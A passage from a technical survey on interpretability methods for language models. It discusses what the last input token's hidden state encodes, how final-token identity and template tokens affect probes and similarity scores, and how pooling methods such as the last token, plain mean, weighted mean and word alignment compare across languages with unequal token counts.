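Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, studied the same transfer for facts, also in Llama-3-8B. They used 12,293 prompts such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of" and measured how much the model's predictions changed when they blocked attention from the subject's tokens. They counted a wrong answer as associated with the subject if blocking attention changed the predictions by more than the average for correct answers. A model might give Chicago as Obama's birthplace, for example, because the two names often occur together. The other wrong answers were closer to guesses.

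In the middle layers, attention brought a large contribution from the subject to the last token when the model answered correctly or made an associated error, and a smaller one when it guessed. The difference between associated errors and guesses follows partly from how Cheang and colleagues defined them, as they acknowledge.

They also compared the last token's states across different prompts within each group. In early layers, the average cosine similarity was about 0.9 in all groups. By layer 25, it had fallen to about 0.2 for correct answers and associated errors, but only to about 0.5 for guesses. The states start nearly the same because they mostly reflect the prompts' shared wording, and they diverge as information about each subject arrives. Guesses made up 60% of the answers, so in most of these prompts the last token received relatively little information about the subject.

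The last token's state seems to reflect whether the model is drawing on what it has learned about the subject more than whether the answer is right. A probe on that state in the top layer separated correct answers from guesses with an AUROC of 0.93, but from associated errors, which also draw on that learned information, with an AUROC of only 0.69.

These results and those for arithmetic suggest caution about the lower layers. If different questions have a similarity of 0.9 there, a high similarity between two states is weak evidence that the model handles two questions in the same way. Hu and colleagues found their largest gap between reasoning and recall in layers 6 to 25 of the 32-layer LLaMA-2-7B-Chat. If this model follows a similar schedule to Llama-3-8B, which nobody has established, the lower part of that range may reflect the kind of question more than the particular question.

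### How far ahead a state looks

The last input token would be a better guide to a long reply if its state also contained information about tokens well after the first. Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) showed in *Future Lens* that a single state can contain some of this information. GPT-J continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with *New*, *York* and *City*. The researchers took the state at *in*, put it at the end of an unrelated prompt and checked whether the model still predicted these words.

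The method worked best when Pal and colleagues replaced the unrelated prompt with ten vectors trained to bring out the information. With states from the middle layers, GPT-J then predicted the token after next correctly more than 48% of the time. A baseline that predicts each token from the one before was right 20.1% of the time. The test included only places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which made success more likely.

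The method recovered the token after next in 95% of cases when the model's confidence in its next token was above 90%, but in only 26% when that confidence was below 30%. So the rest of a familiar name may be much easier to read from a state than the later steps of an uncertain argument.

Information about later tokens doesn't have to come from planning. Rofin and colleagues tested this in Gemma 2 2B. They removed features (learned directions in the state) one at a time at a single position and compared how each removal affected the next prediction and later ones. They also trained a linear map to predict tokens up to five places beyond the next one. This map relied less on features that mainly affected later predictions than on features that mainly affected the next one. The state therefore seems to reveal later tokens mostly because predicting them requires information similar to that needed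 for the next token, which supports the breadcrumbs explanation.

How far ahead a model computes also depends on the task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on an artificial grammar and on finding paths through networks of numbered points. They compressed the states from the whole prompt into a short code and did the same for the top-layer state that produced each output token. Then they measured the mutual information between the two codes, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

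For the grammar, the mutual information fell to about a fifth of its initial value by the tenth output token, but on the path task it stayed high for later points. With short paths, the prompt's states contained more information about the second point between start and goal than about the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compare this to a person working backwards from the goal. The prompt's states also contained information about a second correct path that the model didn't write down.

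This is evidence that a model can prepare several steps of an answer while it reads the prompt. But the code summarized the states of all the prompt's tokens, so the experiment doesn't show that the last token contains the plan. The model could store parts of the plan at earlier positions and retrieve them through attention as it writes.

In a separate experiment on ordinary web text, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues divided the prompt into blocks of 16 tokens and found that the most recent block shared the most information with the state behind the next token. Most of this came from the final token, since the other 15 added much less once its code was known. Earlier blocks also shared some information with that state, but the last token is still the best single place to look for what the model will write next.

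### Two consequences for choosing a token

These studies suggest that the last input token gathers what the model needs for its next prediction, which depends on the form of the reply, although none of them tested this directly. If the reply is a single letter, the model has to select an option by that token, so the state there should reflect much of its work on the problem. If the reply begins with written reasoning, the model only has to predict an opening word such as *To* or *First*, which it may be able to do from the type of problem alone.

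The state may still contain more than this. The path task shows that models can prepare later steps, and pre-caching seems to increase with model size. But predicting the next token doesn't require the state to contain the solution, so a researcher can't assume that it does.

The other inference is that comparing arithmetic with factual recall at this token may capture the main computation for arithmetic but miss it for recall. In a plain sum, the model combines the numbers at the last token and works out the result there. In factual recall, much of the computation seems to happen at the subject's last token, and the result is then passed to the last token of the prompt. Even if a model recalled a fact in the same way in two languages, its states at the last token of the prompt could differ because the answers use different words.

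This affects how to interpret Hu and colleagues' finding that states are more alike across languages for reasoning than for recall. They may have compared the central step of reasoning with the final step of recall. But the evidence on arithmetic comes from prompts where the answer follows immediately, whereas their questions listed four options after the problem. The model could work out a sum before it reads the options, then use the last token mainly to choose a letter. Their logic puzzles may also require work at earlier tokens, as the word problem about cookies seems to.

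Patching could show which of these happens. A researcher could write a sum and a factual question in two languages, transfer states between the two versions of each at every token, and see where the transfer changes the answer. If the answer to the factual question changes at the last token of the subject's name, that token is the place to compare how the model recalls the fact in each language.

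## What the last token's own identity adds

The state at the last token also contains the token itself, because it starts as that token's list of numbers and each layer only adds to it. Two questions that end in the same punctuation mark therefore start with identical states at that position, whatever they ask. A question and its translation start with different states there if they end in different marks.

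### How the final token affects similarity

A simple calculation shows how large this effect can be. Let h = e + g, where e is the part of a state that comes from the token itself and g is the part that comes from the rest of the text. If every e is at right angles to every g, the cosine similarity of two states is:

cos(h1, h2) = (e1 · e2 + g1 · g2) / (|h1| × |h2|)

The table gives the result when e always has length 3, g grows from layer to layer, and the vectors for different tokens are at right angles, as are the vectors for unrelated questions.

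| Length of g | Same token, unrelated questions | Different tokens, same question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

When g is short, as in early layers, the measure mostly compares the tokens. In a real model, each layer also transforms what is already there, so the two parts don't stay separate, but experiments show a similar trend. *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (2025) looked for the vocabulary token whose starting list was closest to each hidden state. From layer 8 upwards, the states became harder to identify this way. The erasure that Feucht and colleagues found starts earlier, but not at tokens like a closing question mark, whose identity may stay readable for longer.

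*TokDrift* (2025) tested the case in the last column. It rewrote program code so that the model split it into different tokens while the meaning stayed the same, then compared the states at the last token of each changed stretch. In most cases the states were very similar in the middle layers and less similar at the output layer. But for some changes in spacing, the states had low similarity in the middle layers too, so researchers can't assume that these layers always remove the effect of tokenization.

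### A question mark for every language

Hu and colleagues dealt with this problem by giving any question that lacked a question mark the one used in its language. The example prompt for their reasoning dataset ends in "Answer:", so without this change they would have compared states at a colon for reasoning with states at a question mark for most factual questions.

One reason they give is that inconsistent final tokens could make the states unreliable, especially in the bottom layers. The other is that they expect the question mark to make the model start preparing its answer, which is the process they want to study.

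The adjustment gives both kinds of task the same final mark within a language, but not across languages. Arabic has a mirrored question mark (؟), and Chinese and Japanese normally use a full-width one (？), which is a separate character from the English mark. The other seven languages in the study use the English mark. If the questions follow these conventions, the final character is the same in 22 of the 45 language pairs (21 that share the English mark, plus Chinese and Japanese) and differs in the other 23.

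French may add to this number because it puts a space before the question mark, as in one of the paper's examples. Some models have a separate token for a question mark that follows a space. If that is the case here, French would differ from the other six languages that use the ordinary mark, and 29 of the 45 pairs would have different final tokens.

These mismatches should lower similarity in the early layers for both reasoning and recall, so they don't readily explain why reasoning scored higher. They matter more for using the scores to judge how differently a model handles English and Arabic. The stricter neuron measure may be especially sensitive to them.

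### Is the question mark a trigger?

The second reason is a claim about how models work, and the evidence for it varies by model. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) gave three models extra training on short puzzles such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" They then set the states of selected tokens to zero at one layer and checked whether the model still answered correctly.

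In the 12-layer GPT-2 Small, accuracy stayed high when the researchers kept only the question mark's state at layer 4 or at any of the last five layers, and was low when they removed only that state. When they tested question marks and full stops together, these tokens were both necessary and sufficient for a correct answer in five layers of GPT-2, one layer of a 24-layer DeepSeek model, and no layers of Gemma.

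Full stops can also hold information about the sentence before them. Chauhan and colleagues replaced the state at the first full stop with the state from another prompt, then asked the model about the other prompt's first sentence. When they replaced the state at layer 4, the DeepSeek model answered as if it had read that sentence about 60% of the time, compared with about 20% at other layers. The same replacement had a negligible effect in Gemma.

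The late-layer result for GPT-2 is partly expected, because the model answers from that position. Setting states to zero also creates conditions that never occur in normal use. At layer 4, GPT-2 did well with only the question mark's state, but did worse as the researchers restored more of the other tokens while leaving the full stops at zero. These experiments test whether the question mark holds information, not whether it makes the model start preparing an answer. One could test that by asking the same question with a question mark, with a full stop and with no mark.

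### A shared colon

In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) show how much a shared ending can contribute. Their prompts ask for facts, such as the capital of Canada, and end with "The answer is:" in each language. In LLaMA-2-7B and BLOOM-560M, they compared the final token's state in English with its state in other languages.

LLaMA-2 usually treats the colon as a separate token, and similarity was high from the early layers. The exceptions were the English–Japanese and English–Chinese pairs, because the Japanese and Chinese prompts use a different colon character from the English ones. BLOOM often merges the colon with the preceding word, so an English prompt ends in the token *is:* and a Spanish one in *es:*. In Arabic, Catalan and French, it can leave the colon separate. Early similarity was lower in BLOOM, which Wang and colleagues attribute to these mismatches.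 Ending prompts with the same character therefore doesn't ensure that they end with the same token.

Different endings did not keep the states apart for long. Average similarity rose to a peak of about 0.8 in the middle layers of both models. To find out what this similarity reflected, Wang and colleagues compared three kinds of pairs across languages:

| Pair | Example | Where similarity falls in LLaMA-2 | Where it falls in BLOOM |
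|---|---|---|---|
| Same fact | The capital of Canada in both languages | Layer 28 | Layer 19 |
| Same relation, different fact | The capital of Canada and the capital of Spain | Layer 12 | Layer 15 |
| Different relation | The capital of Canada and the official language of Spain | About layer 9 | About layer 9 |

Until about layer 9, unrelated facts also scored high, so a high similarity didn't show that two prompts asked the same thing. In LLaMA-2, the measure clearly distinguished a translation from a question about another country only after layer 12.

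Hu and colleagues used the chat version of the same model. If the layers play similar roles in both versions, similarity in layers 6 to 8 reflects little of a question's content, and similarity in layers 9 to 11 mostly reflects what kind of question it is. They found their largest gap in layers 6 to 25, most of which are above layer 11, so the shared ending alone is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The exact layers could differ, though, because the two studies' prompts end differently.

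### Reading a template token

A chat template removes the problem of different final marks by ending every prompt in the same tokens, so only attention can make the states at those tokens differ. Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether attention carries enough information there.

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, trained probes to tell short-term choices from long-term ones in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. Each prompt contained a question and one of two answers. For example, "Organizational focus should be on" could continue with "Firefighting and troubleshooting" or with "Culture-building and capability development". When they switched from reading the newline that ends the template to reading the last token of the answer, accuracy at the best layer rose from about 93% to 99.2%. They also computed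 a steering vector, which a researcher adds to a model's hidden states to push its output in a chosen direction. The vector's length rose from 2.62 to 30.30 with the same switch.

The newline's state contained most of the relevant information, since a probe on it was right 93% of the time, although Rios-Sialer and colleagues describe the earlier vector as essentially noise. They tested on 120 prompts, a fifth of their 300 pairs, so the gain in accuracy amounts to seven or eight prompts. The vector changes much more, but its length also depends on how much the states at a position vary, and the newline is the same token in every prompt, unlike the last word of an answer.

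The last word's identity may also have helped the probe directly. Accuracy was already about 80% in the lowest layer, where little context has reached the token, and a word such as *troubleshooting* may suggest a short-term answer by itself. When the researchers shuffled the labels, accuracy fell to about 50% at every layer, but this doesn't rule out an effect of word identity, because shuffling also breaks any link between words and labels. The same probe was more than 95% accurate at its best layer on a second set of prompts with different vocabulary, which is better evidence that it didn't rely only on particular words.

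Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had better results with template tokens in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They let Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose between pairs of tasks and used the choices to score how strongly each model favoured each task. They then trained probes to predict these scores from the model's state after it read a single task.

They compared the marker that ends the user's turn, the word that names the assistant's role, and the final newline. On Gemma, the correlations between predicted and actual scores differed by less than 0.01 across these positions. Averaging over the task's tokens did visibly worse. On Qwen, the role word and the newline did slightly better than the end-of-turn marker. With the position they chose for each model, the correlation on new tasks was about 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen.

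Patching showed that Gemma also uses the state at the end-of-turn marker. Gilg and colleagues gave the model the same two tasks in the opposite order, stored the marker's states from that run and inserted them into the original run. This flipped the choice in 56.9% of 9,611 cases. Patching a single layer had almost no effect up to layer 24, flipped more than half the choices in layers 28 to 34, and had almost no effect at layer 35.

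In a smaller test, the patch flipped about 84% of choices when the two runs contained the same tasks and about 31% when they contained unrelated ones, so the marker seems to hold both the preferred task's position and something about the task itself. Patching only the newline immediately after the marker had no effect in a pilot, so adjacent template tokens can have very different effects.

### Why the two studies differ

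Rios-Sialer and colleagues compared one template token with the last word of the content, whereas Gilg and colleagues compared template tokens with each other and with an average over the task. A template token could be as good as its neighbours and still be worse than the last word.

The information sought also differs. The probes on Gemma and Qwen predicted how much the model favoured a task it was about to carry out, and that preference could affect how its reply began. In the study of temporal preferences, the prompt already contained the answer, and the researchers had assigned its label. Carrying that label forward to the newline would have been less useful, since the model's reply might not depend on it.

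Another experiment by Rios-Sialer and colleagues supports this explanation. They asked the same model to choose between two investments. At the end-of-turn marker, the states for short-term and long-term choices overlapped heavily. By the word *assistant*, three tokens later, they had separated cleanly. This evidence comes from two-dimensional plots, so there is no accuracy to compare with the 93%. But it shows that template tokens in this model can clearly reflect a choice that the model has to make itself.

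### Checks for the effect of the final token

The simplest precaution is to end every prompt with the same token. Researchers should compare the tokens themselves, because a colon or question mark that looks the same in two prompts may belong to a token that also includes a space or part of a word. If the prompts end in different punctuation, a shared ending such as a chat template can replace it, but this also makes otherwise unrelated questions look more similar.

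Unrelated questions can measure this shared part. For each layer, a researcher can calculate:

content similarity = average similarity of translations − average similarity of unrelated questions

The averages for translations and for unrelated questions should use the same languages and endings. If translations score 0.95 at layer 5 and unrelated questions score 0.93, the difference is only 0.02. If the scores at layer 18 are 0.80 and 0.35, the difference is 0.45, so the lower translation score is much better evidence of shared content. In a comparison like Hu and colleagues', reasoning and recall need separate baselines because all the reasoning questions end in the same sentence.

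It also helps to read several neighbouring positions, such as the last word of the question, the question mark, the end-of-turn marker and the final template token. If a result appears at only one of them, it may depend on that token's identity or on a step the model carries out there. A result that appears at all of them depends less on the choice of token.

Layer-by-layer results should include the starting state, before any attention. There, a probe on a token that all prompts share can do no better than chance. When Rios-Sialer and colleagues trained probes to detect errors in multi-step arithmetic, accuracy was 50.0% at layer 0, 82.3% at layer 5 and 95.3% at layer 25. A probe that beats chance on the starting state must be using the token itself. Success a few layers later is harder to interpret, because attention may already have brought in information from earlier tokens. On Gemma,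 the probes for task preferences already reached a correlation of about 0.6 at layer 2, even though they read template tokens that were the same in every prompt.

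## Comparing languages whose token counts differ

A question and its translation usually have different numbers of tokens, even when they end in the same one. Hu and colleagues gave this as one reason for reading the last input token, but several other methods also make the question and its translation comparable.

### Why translations differ in length

Developers usually build a model's vocabulary from a large sample of text. They start with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merge the most frequent adjacent pair. If the sample is mostly English, common English words become single tokens, while many words in other languages stay in pieces. The effect is largest for scripts that are rare in the sample. *MEXA* (Kargaran, Modarressi and colleagues, 2024) notes that the first Llama model essentially splits Arabic into characters, so a five-letter Arabic word takes about five tokens. If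 a character has no token of its own, the tokenizer may split it into bytes. The Chinese character for water, 水, is three bytes long, so it could take three tokens, whereas *water* normally takes one.

Fertility, the average number of tokens per word, is the usual measure of how token counts differ between languages. If fertility were 1.4 in English and 2.1 in German, a 20-word question would take 28 tokens in English and 42 in German. Real differences can be much larger, and *DEPART* (Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which fertility varies by orders of magnitude across languages. The paper defines a word as anything between two spaces, which makes fertility hard to interpret for Chinese, Japanese and Thai, where a whole clause may contain no spaces. Comparing the token counts of a sentence and its translation avoids this problem, but the result depends on which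 language is the reference.

Languages also use different numbers of words to say the same thing. The German compound *Hauptstadt*, for example, can become two words in English, "capital city". So translations would still differ in length even if the vocabulary covered all languages equally well.

### Why token 5 does not match token 5

The German translation of "I bought two apples yesterday." is "Ich kaufte gestern zwei Äpfel." A model might have a token for every English word but split two of the German words. The last column shows the German sentence without any splits.

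| Position | English | German with split words | German with whole words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I | Ich (I) | Ich (I) |
| 2 | bought | kauf | kaufte (bought) |
| 3 | two | te | gestern (yesterday) |
| 4 | apples | gestern (yesterday) | zwei (two) |
| 5 | yesterday | zwei (two) | Äpfel (apples) |
| 6 | . | Ä | . |
| 7 | | pfel | |
| 8 | | . | |

Comparing the fifth tokens means comparing *yesterday* with *zwei*, so a low similarity would not be evidence of how the model handles the two languages. The words can be misaligned even when the token counts are equal, because the time comes before the object in German. In the last column, the fifth tokens are *yesterday* and *Äpfel*.

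Pairing words by meaning solves only part of the problem. At *yesterday*, the model has already read what the speaker bought, while at *gestern* it has read only that the speaker bought something. The two states can therefore differ even if the model treats the two words identically. In this example, only the final full stops come after the whole content in both languages.

### Reducing each question to one vector

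Reading only the last input token gives one state per layer, however long the question is, but it misses any information the model stores at earlier tokens.

The plain mean averages the states of all the tokens, so it keeps information that never reaches the last one. Kargaran and colleagues object that in a model whose attention runs only backwards, the mean favours words at the start of a sentence. Each word can influence only its own states and later ones, so earlier words can affect more of the states in the average.

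The mean also gives more weight to words split into more tokens. In the example, *apples* supplies one of six English states, or 17% of the average, while *Äpfel* supplies two of eight, or 25%. So the plain mean produces vectors of the same size for both languages but weights their content differently.

A position-weighted mean, which Muennighoff proposed in 2022, gives later tokens more influence because they can draw on more context. For a question with T tokens and states h_1 to h_T at some layer, it is:

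weighted mean = w_1 × h_1 + … + w_T × h_T, with w_t = t / (1 + 2 + … + T)

In a six-token sentence, the weights rise from 1/21 for the first token to 6/21 for the last. The last token's weight is 2 / (T + 1), where T is the number of tokens, so it shrinks as the text gets longer. The table compares a 15-token question with a 40-token translation.

| Method | Last token's weight, 15 tokens | Last token's weight, 40 tokens |
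|---|---|---|
| Last token only | 100% | 100% |
| Plain mean | 6.7% | 2.5% |
| Position-weighted mean | 12.5% | 4.9% |

The position-weighted mean is a compromise between using only the last token and taking the plain mean, but it's much closer to the plain mean. If the model does something important only at the final token, both averages may dilute it, especially in the language that needs more tokens.

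### Asking for one word

Changing the prompt can also make the last token more informative. Jiang and colleagues (2023) put each sentence in the template *This sentence: "…" means in one word:* and read the model's state at the last token. To predict a suitable word, the model has to gather the sentence's meaning at that position.

The difficulty is choosing the template's language. Al Ali, Hämmerl and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Multilingual Classification and Translation Performance of LLMs with Cross-Lingual Alignment*, studied 44 languages and pointed out that a careful comparison would need a human translation of the template for each. An English template is easier, but the result also reflects how well the model connects each language with English. Kargaran and colleagues avoided templates because their models were not trained to follow instructions and their texts were in many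 languages.

Al Ali and colleagues therefore devised a version without instructions. They show the model five descriptions in the language under study, each followed by the thing described, such as "third planet from the Sun in the Solar System" and then "Earth". They put the sentence they want to study last, as if it were a sixth description, and read the state from which the model would name the thing. The descriptions come from Wikidata, where their quality varies, and the five may not describe the same things in every language.

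Either prompt changes what the model does. After "What is the sum of 3 and 4?", the model prepares an answer. With a template for stating the question's meaning in one word, the model may instead prepare a word such as *addition*. Such a template is suitable for studying meaning but not for studying how the model solves the problem.

### Aligning words

A researcher can also keep several vectors per sentence and match them by meaning. Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, used a program called SimAlign to find which words in a sentence correspond to which words in its translation. They then averaged the states of each word's tokens:

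z_w = (sum of h_t over the tokens t in word w) / (number of tokens in word w)

In the example, the researcher could average the states at *Ä* and *pfel* to represent *Äpfel*, then compare that average with the state at *apples*. This preserves detail that a sentence average hides, and a split word no longer counts more than a whole one. But the result depends on the program's matches, and some words have no counterpart. The matched words also still have different text before them, as *yesterday* and *gestern* do. Feucht and colleagues found that a model may represent a multi-token word as a whole only at its last token, so averaging over the word's pieces could weaken the signal.

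### Restricting the answer to one token

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) avoided the problem of differing token counts in *Do Llamas Work in English?* by studying one-token answers. They asked Llama 2 to translate a word between two languages other than English and applied the logit lens at the position where the model would give the translation. For a translation of the French *fleur* into Chinese, for example, they could compare the probabilities of *flower* and 花 at each layer. In the middle layers, the English word was often more probable than the correct translation, which overtook it only in the upper layers.

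This method needs no pooling and reads the state that produces the answer. It gives a result in words, which is easier to interpret than a similarity score. But it works only for single-token answers, and a language that the model splits into characters has few of those.

The restriction to one token may affect the conclusion. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, had four models write 720 sentences each and checked whether each word's English equivalent appeared in the lens's readings. When the models wrote Mandarin, the English equivalent appeared for 71% of words in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B, which was trained on the most languages. Nouns and verbs often appeared in English first, but in the Llama and Aya models, grammatical words such as prepositions and articles seldom did.

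Schut and colleagues conclude that models make important decisions in a space close to English. By contrast, they read the single-token study as evidence for a space that belongs to no particular language. The two studies also used different models and tests, so answer length may not explain the disagreement. But a test that uses only nouns would miss the difference between nouns and prepositions. Studying whole sentences brought back the problem of differing lengths, and in some experiments Schut and colleagues had to use rules of thumb to compare texts.

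### Last token or weighted mean?

Kargaran and colleagues tested whether the choice between two of these methods matters in practice. Their aim was to predict how well a model works in a language without running a full set of tests in it. They took 100 English sentences from FLORES-200, a professionally translated collection, and compared each one with its translation and with the translations of the others. The score for a language at one layer is:

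MEXA score = share of sentences whose similarity to their own translation is higher than that of any mismatched pair involving either one

A score of 1 means the model's states match every sentence to its correct translation. Kargaran and colleagues preferred this score to average cosine similarity because, in some languages, unrelated sentences are almost as similar to English sentences as translations are. In Gemma 1 7B, the average similarity of translations and that of unrelated sentences had a correlation of 0.92 across languages. The average similarity of translations had a correlation of 0.77 with reading comprehension accuracy, compared with 0.93 for the MEXA score.

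They calculated scores for nine models using the last token and the position-weighted mean, averaged the scores over all layers, and correlated them with accuracy on three tests. They then repeated this with 103 Bible verses. The table gives the correlations, averaged over the models.

| Test | FLORES, last token | FLORES, weighted mean | Bible, last token | Bible, weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
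| Belebele (reading comprehension) | 0.917 | 0.899 | 0.815 | 0.850 |
| m-MMLU (exam questions) | 0.955 | 0.951 | 0.757 | 0.882 |
| m-ARC (science questions) | 0.920 | 0.939 | 0.747 | 0.902 |

On FLORES, the weighted mean and the last token both had an average correlation of 0.93. On the Bible, the average fell to 0.88 for the weighted mean and 0.77 for the last token. Kargaran and colleagues suspect that the models have memorized many verses, especially in English. In one large training collection, they found exact Bible sentences in 92 times as many documents as exact FLORES sentences. If a model has memorized a verse, its state at the last token may mainly serve to predict the next word instead of representing the verse's meaning.

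They didn't test this explanation, for example by comparing well-known verses with obscure ones, but it fits the earlier evidence that the last token mostly gathers what the model needs for its next prediction. It also suggests that researchers studying reasoning should be careful with well-known benchmark questions. These may appear in a model's training text, usually in English, so the last token could reflect a remembered continuation in one language and an actual attempt to solve the problem in another.

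### The ranking depends on the measure

In a broader comparison, Al Ali and colleagues (August 2026) combined five ways of getting a vector from a sentence with several measures of similarity. They also added a score based only on tokenization, for a total of 27 scores, and checked how well each one predicted the performance of six models across languages. No method was always best, but the position-weighted mean was best more often than any other.

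The table shows the correlations with reading comprehension for two of the models. Retrieval measures how often a sentence's closest match in the other language is its translation. Neuron-wise correlation measures, for each number in the vector, how closely its values for the sentences in one language follow its values for the translations, and averages the results.

| Method | Gemma-3-12B-it, retrieval | Gemma-3-12B-it, neuron-wise | Qwen3-14B-Base, retrieval | Qwen3-14B-Base, neuron-wise |
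|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | 0.806 | 0.692 | 0.814 | 0.512 |
| Plain mean | 0.652 | 0.844 | 0.893 | 0.914 |
| Position-weighted mean | 0.692 | 0.850 | 0.897 | 0.910 |
| English one-word prompt | 0.659 | 0.837 | 0.854 | 0.917 |
| Five descriptions | 0.826 | 0.818 | 0.914 | 0.505 |

For Gemma, the last token did much better than the plain mean on retrieval but much worse on neuron-wise correlation, so a researcher who tried only one measure would recommend whichever method it favored. For Qwen, the mean was better on both measures.

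Results for average cosine similarity, the measure that Hu and colleagues used, varied just as much. In Qwen3-14B-Base, its correlation with reading comprehension was 0.42 for the last token, 0.59 for the plain mean and 0.80 for the weighted mean. In Ministral-3-14B-Base, the figures were 0.88, 0.74 and 0.90. The weighted mean gave the highest correlation in both models, but the plain mean gave a higher correlation than the last token only in Qwen.

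The English one-word prompt did best for several models on a test of sorting texts by topic. Al Ali and colleagues point out that the instructions for that test were in English too. The prompt may have done well because it partly measures how a model handles English instructions followed by text in another language, which is what the test requires.

Both studies judge a method by how well it predicts which languages a model is good at. That is a reasonable way to test a measure of shared meaning, but not a method for studying reasoning. The texts were mostly statements, so the model usually had no question to answer at the last token. A position that predicts performance only moderately well could still be the right place to see how a model begins an answer.

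### Models that never shared any training

Zhou and colleagues (August 2026) compared pooling methods while studying whether small models, each trained on a single language, represent translations in similar ways. Because the models were trained separately, the tenth number in an English model's state has no connection with the tenth number in a French model's state, so cosine similarity between the two states would be meaningless. The researchers instead used a measure called CKA, which is high when sentences that are similar to each other in one model are also similar to each other in the other.

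They measured this for correct translations in 36 language pairs, and again after shuffling the sentences so that each was paired with an unrelated one. The table shows averages over four collections of text.

| Method | Translations | Shuffled sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Position-weighted mean | 0.76 | 0.18 |
| Word-aligned tokens | 0.36 | 0.03 |

The main conclusion holds for all three methods, since translations scored far higher than unrelated sentences with each. Similarity also increased with the amount of training text whichever method Zhou and colleagues used. But the sizes of the scores aren't comparable across methods. Word alignment's score of 0.36 looks low next to the other two, even though it is about twelve times the shuffled score, compared with about four times for the weighted mean. The weighted mean separates translations from unrelated sentences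 most clearly when measured by the difference between their scores, while word alignment does so when measured by the ratio.

The comparison didn't include reading the last token, so it can't show how that method would rank. It does show that an average over a sentence can capture something a model uses at a single token. Zhou and colleagues used the position-weighted means to learn a rotation from one model's states to another's. At the top layer, comparing the raw vectors found the right translation for 0.2% of sentences, and rotating them first raised this to 88.7%.

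They then applied the same rotations to prompts such as "The capital of France is". They took the English model's states at the last token of a country's name, rotated them, and substituted them for the German model's states for a different country. This raised the probability of the capital that matched the English prompt in 85% of cases. Transferring states within the German model did so in 98% of cases, and substituting random states did so in about half. The researchers made the substitution at the country's name instead of the end of the prompt so that the German model would have to carry the information forward itself.

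### A case where the mean clearly won

The largest advantage for the plain mean comes from an experiment on steering. Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*, gave models worked examples in English followed by a question in another language. To help a model adjust, they added a language vector to its hidden states. This vector is the average difference between the states for texts in the other language and the states for the same texts in English:

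language vector = average over texts of (pooled state in the other language − pooled state in English)

Without steering, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved 61.0% of mathematical word problems across 12 languages. Steering with vectors pooled by the plain mean over tokens raised this to 65.9%, while vectors from the last token lowered it to 59.9%. The mean did better in 11 languages and tied in Japanese, where neither vector changed the result. Random vectors of the same length as the mean-pooled ones reached 62.4%, so the last-token vectors seem to have contained little useful information about language.

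Kirtane and Huang explain that signs of a text's language are spread over all its tokens, while the last token is sensitive to its position and to punctuation. The way they built the texts suggests a more specific reason why the last token is a poor place to look for the difference between languages. Each text contained six questions with their answers, and both language versions had the same working in English and the same numerical answers. The last token therefore came after a stretch of identical English.

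This experiment is good evidence for using the mean to capture which language a text is in. It provides little evidence about the last input token of a question, where the model has just read the other language and is about to answer. Having less information about the language in that token's state may even help a study of reasoning, by making it easier to see whether the model solves the problem the same way in both languages.

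### When part of the prompt stays in English

Averaging hidden states over the whole prompt can mislead if the prompt mixes languages. In *Understanding LLMs' Cross-Lingual Context Retrieval*, Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave models an English passage and a question about it in one of several languages, to be answered by copying words from the passage. Most of the prompt can therefore be the same for every language. If the passage comes before the question, the hidden states at its tokens are also identical, because no token attends to later ones. The average would then show high similarity between languages even if the model understood only the English question.

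Gao and colleagues therefore analysed the question and the passage separately in one part of their study. For each token, they estimated how much its state at each layer contributed to the answer, then found the layer by which 95% of the total contribution had accumulated. They conclude that the models first turn the question into a form that is similar across languages, then use this form to find the answer in the English passage. Reading only one pooled vector per layer would make these two phases harder to distinguish.

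They also defined a similarity score with a built-in baseline:

similarity ratio = average similarity of a sample and its translation / average similarity of different samples in the same language

If translations score 0.8 and different samples score 0.5, the ratio is 1.6. A ratio near 1 means translations are about as alike as different samples. Taking the ratio serves the same purpose as subtracting a baseline. A translated pair in this study also shares its English passage, which different samples may not, so part of a high ratio could come from the passage instead of the question.

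### What unequal token counts can justify

Recent studies have cited differences in tokenization as a reason to choose the mean. Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues (2026), in *LINGUAMAP*, compared multiple-choice prompts in English with translations into Spanish, French, Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. They averaged over all the tokens because a token-by-token comparison is sensitive to differences in tokenization and would require complicated alignment. They acknowledge that the average hides differences between individual tokens.

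In their two models, Qwen-3-32B and Bloom-7.1B, similarity rose sharply in the early layers, stayed stable in the middle and fell in the last ones. They take this as support for three stages, in which the model understands the prompt, solves the task and then writes in the right language. However, their formula compares only translations, with no baseline from unrelated prompts, so the stable similarity in the middle layers could also reflect the multiple-choice format that all the prompts share.

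Uppadhyay and colleagues chose the mean for much the same reason. They used CKA at the middle layer of seven models to measure each language's similarity to English, and found that this predicted accuracy better than the other continuous measures they tested, including fertility. Accuracy was 6.5 percentage points higher on tests of understanding and 9.4 points higher on tests of reasoning for each standard deviation increase in similarity. It was 2.1 and 5.1 points lower for each standard deviation increase in fertility, but those estimates were also compatible with no effect. The effect of fertility varied considerably between models, so token counts may still matter for some of them.

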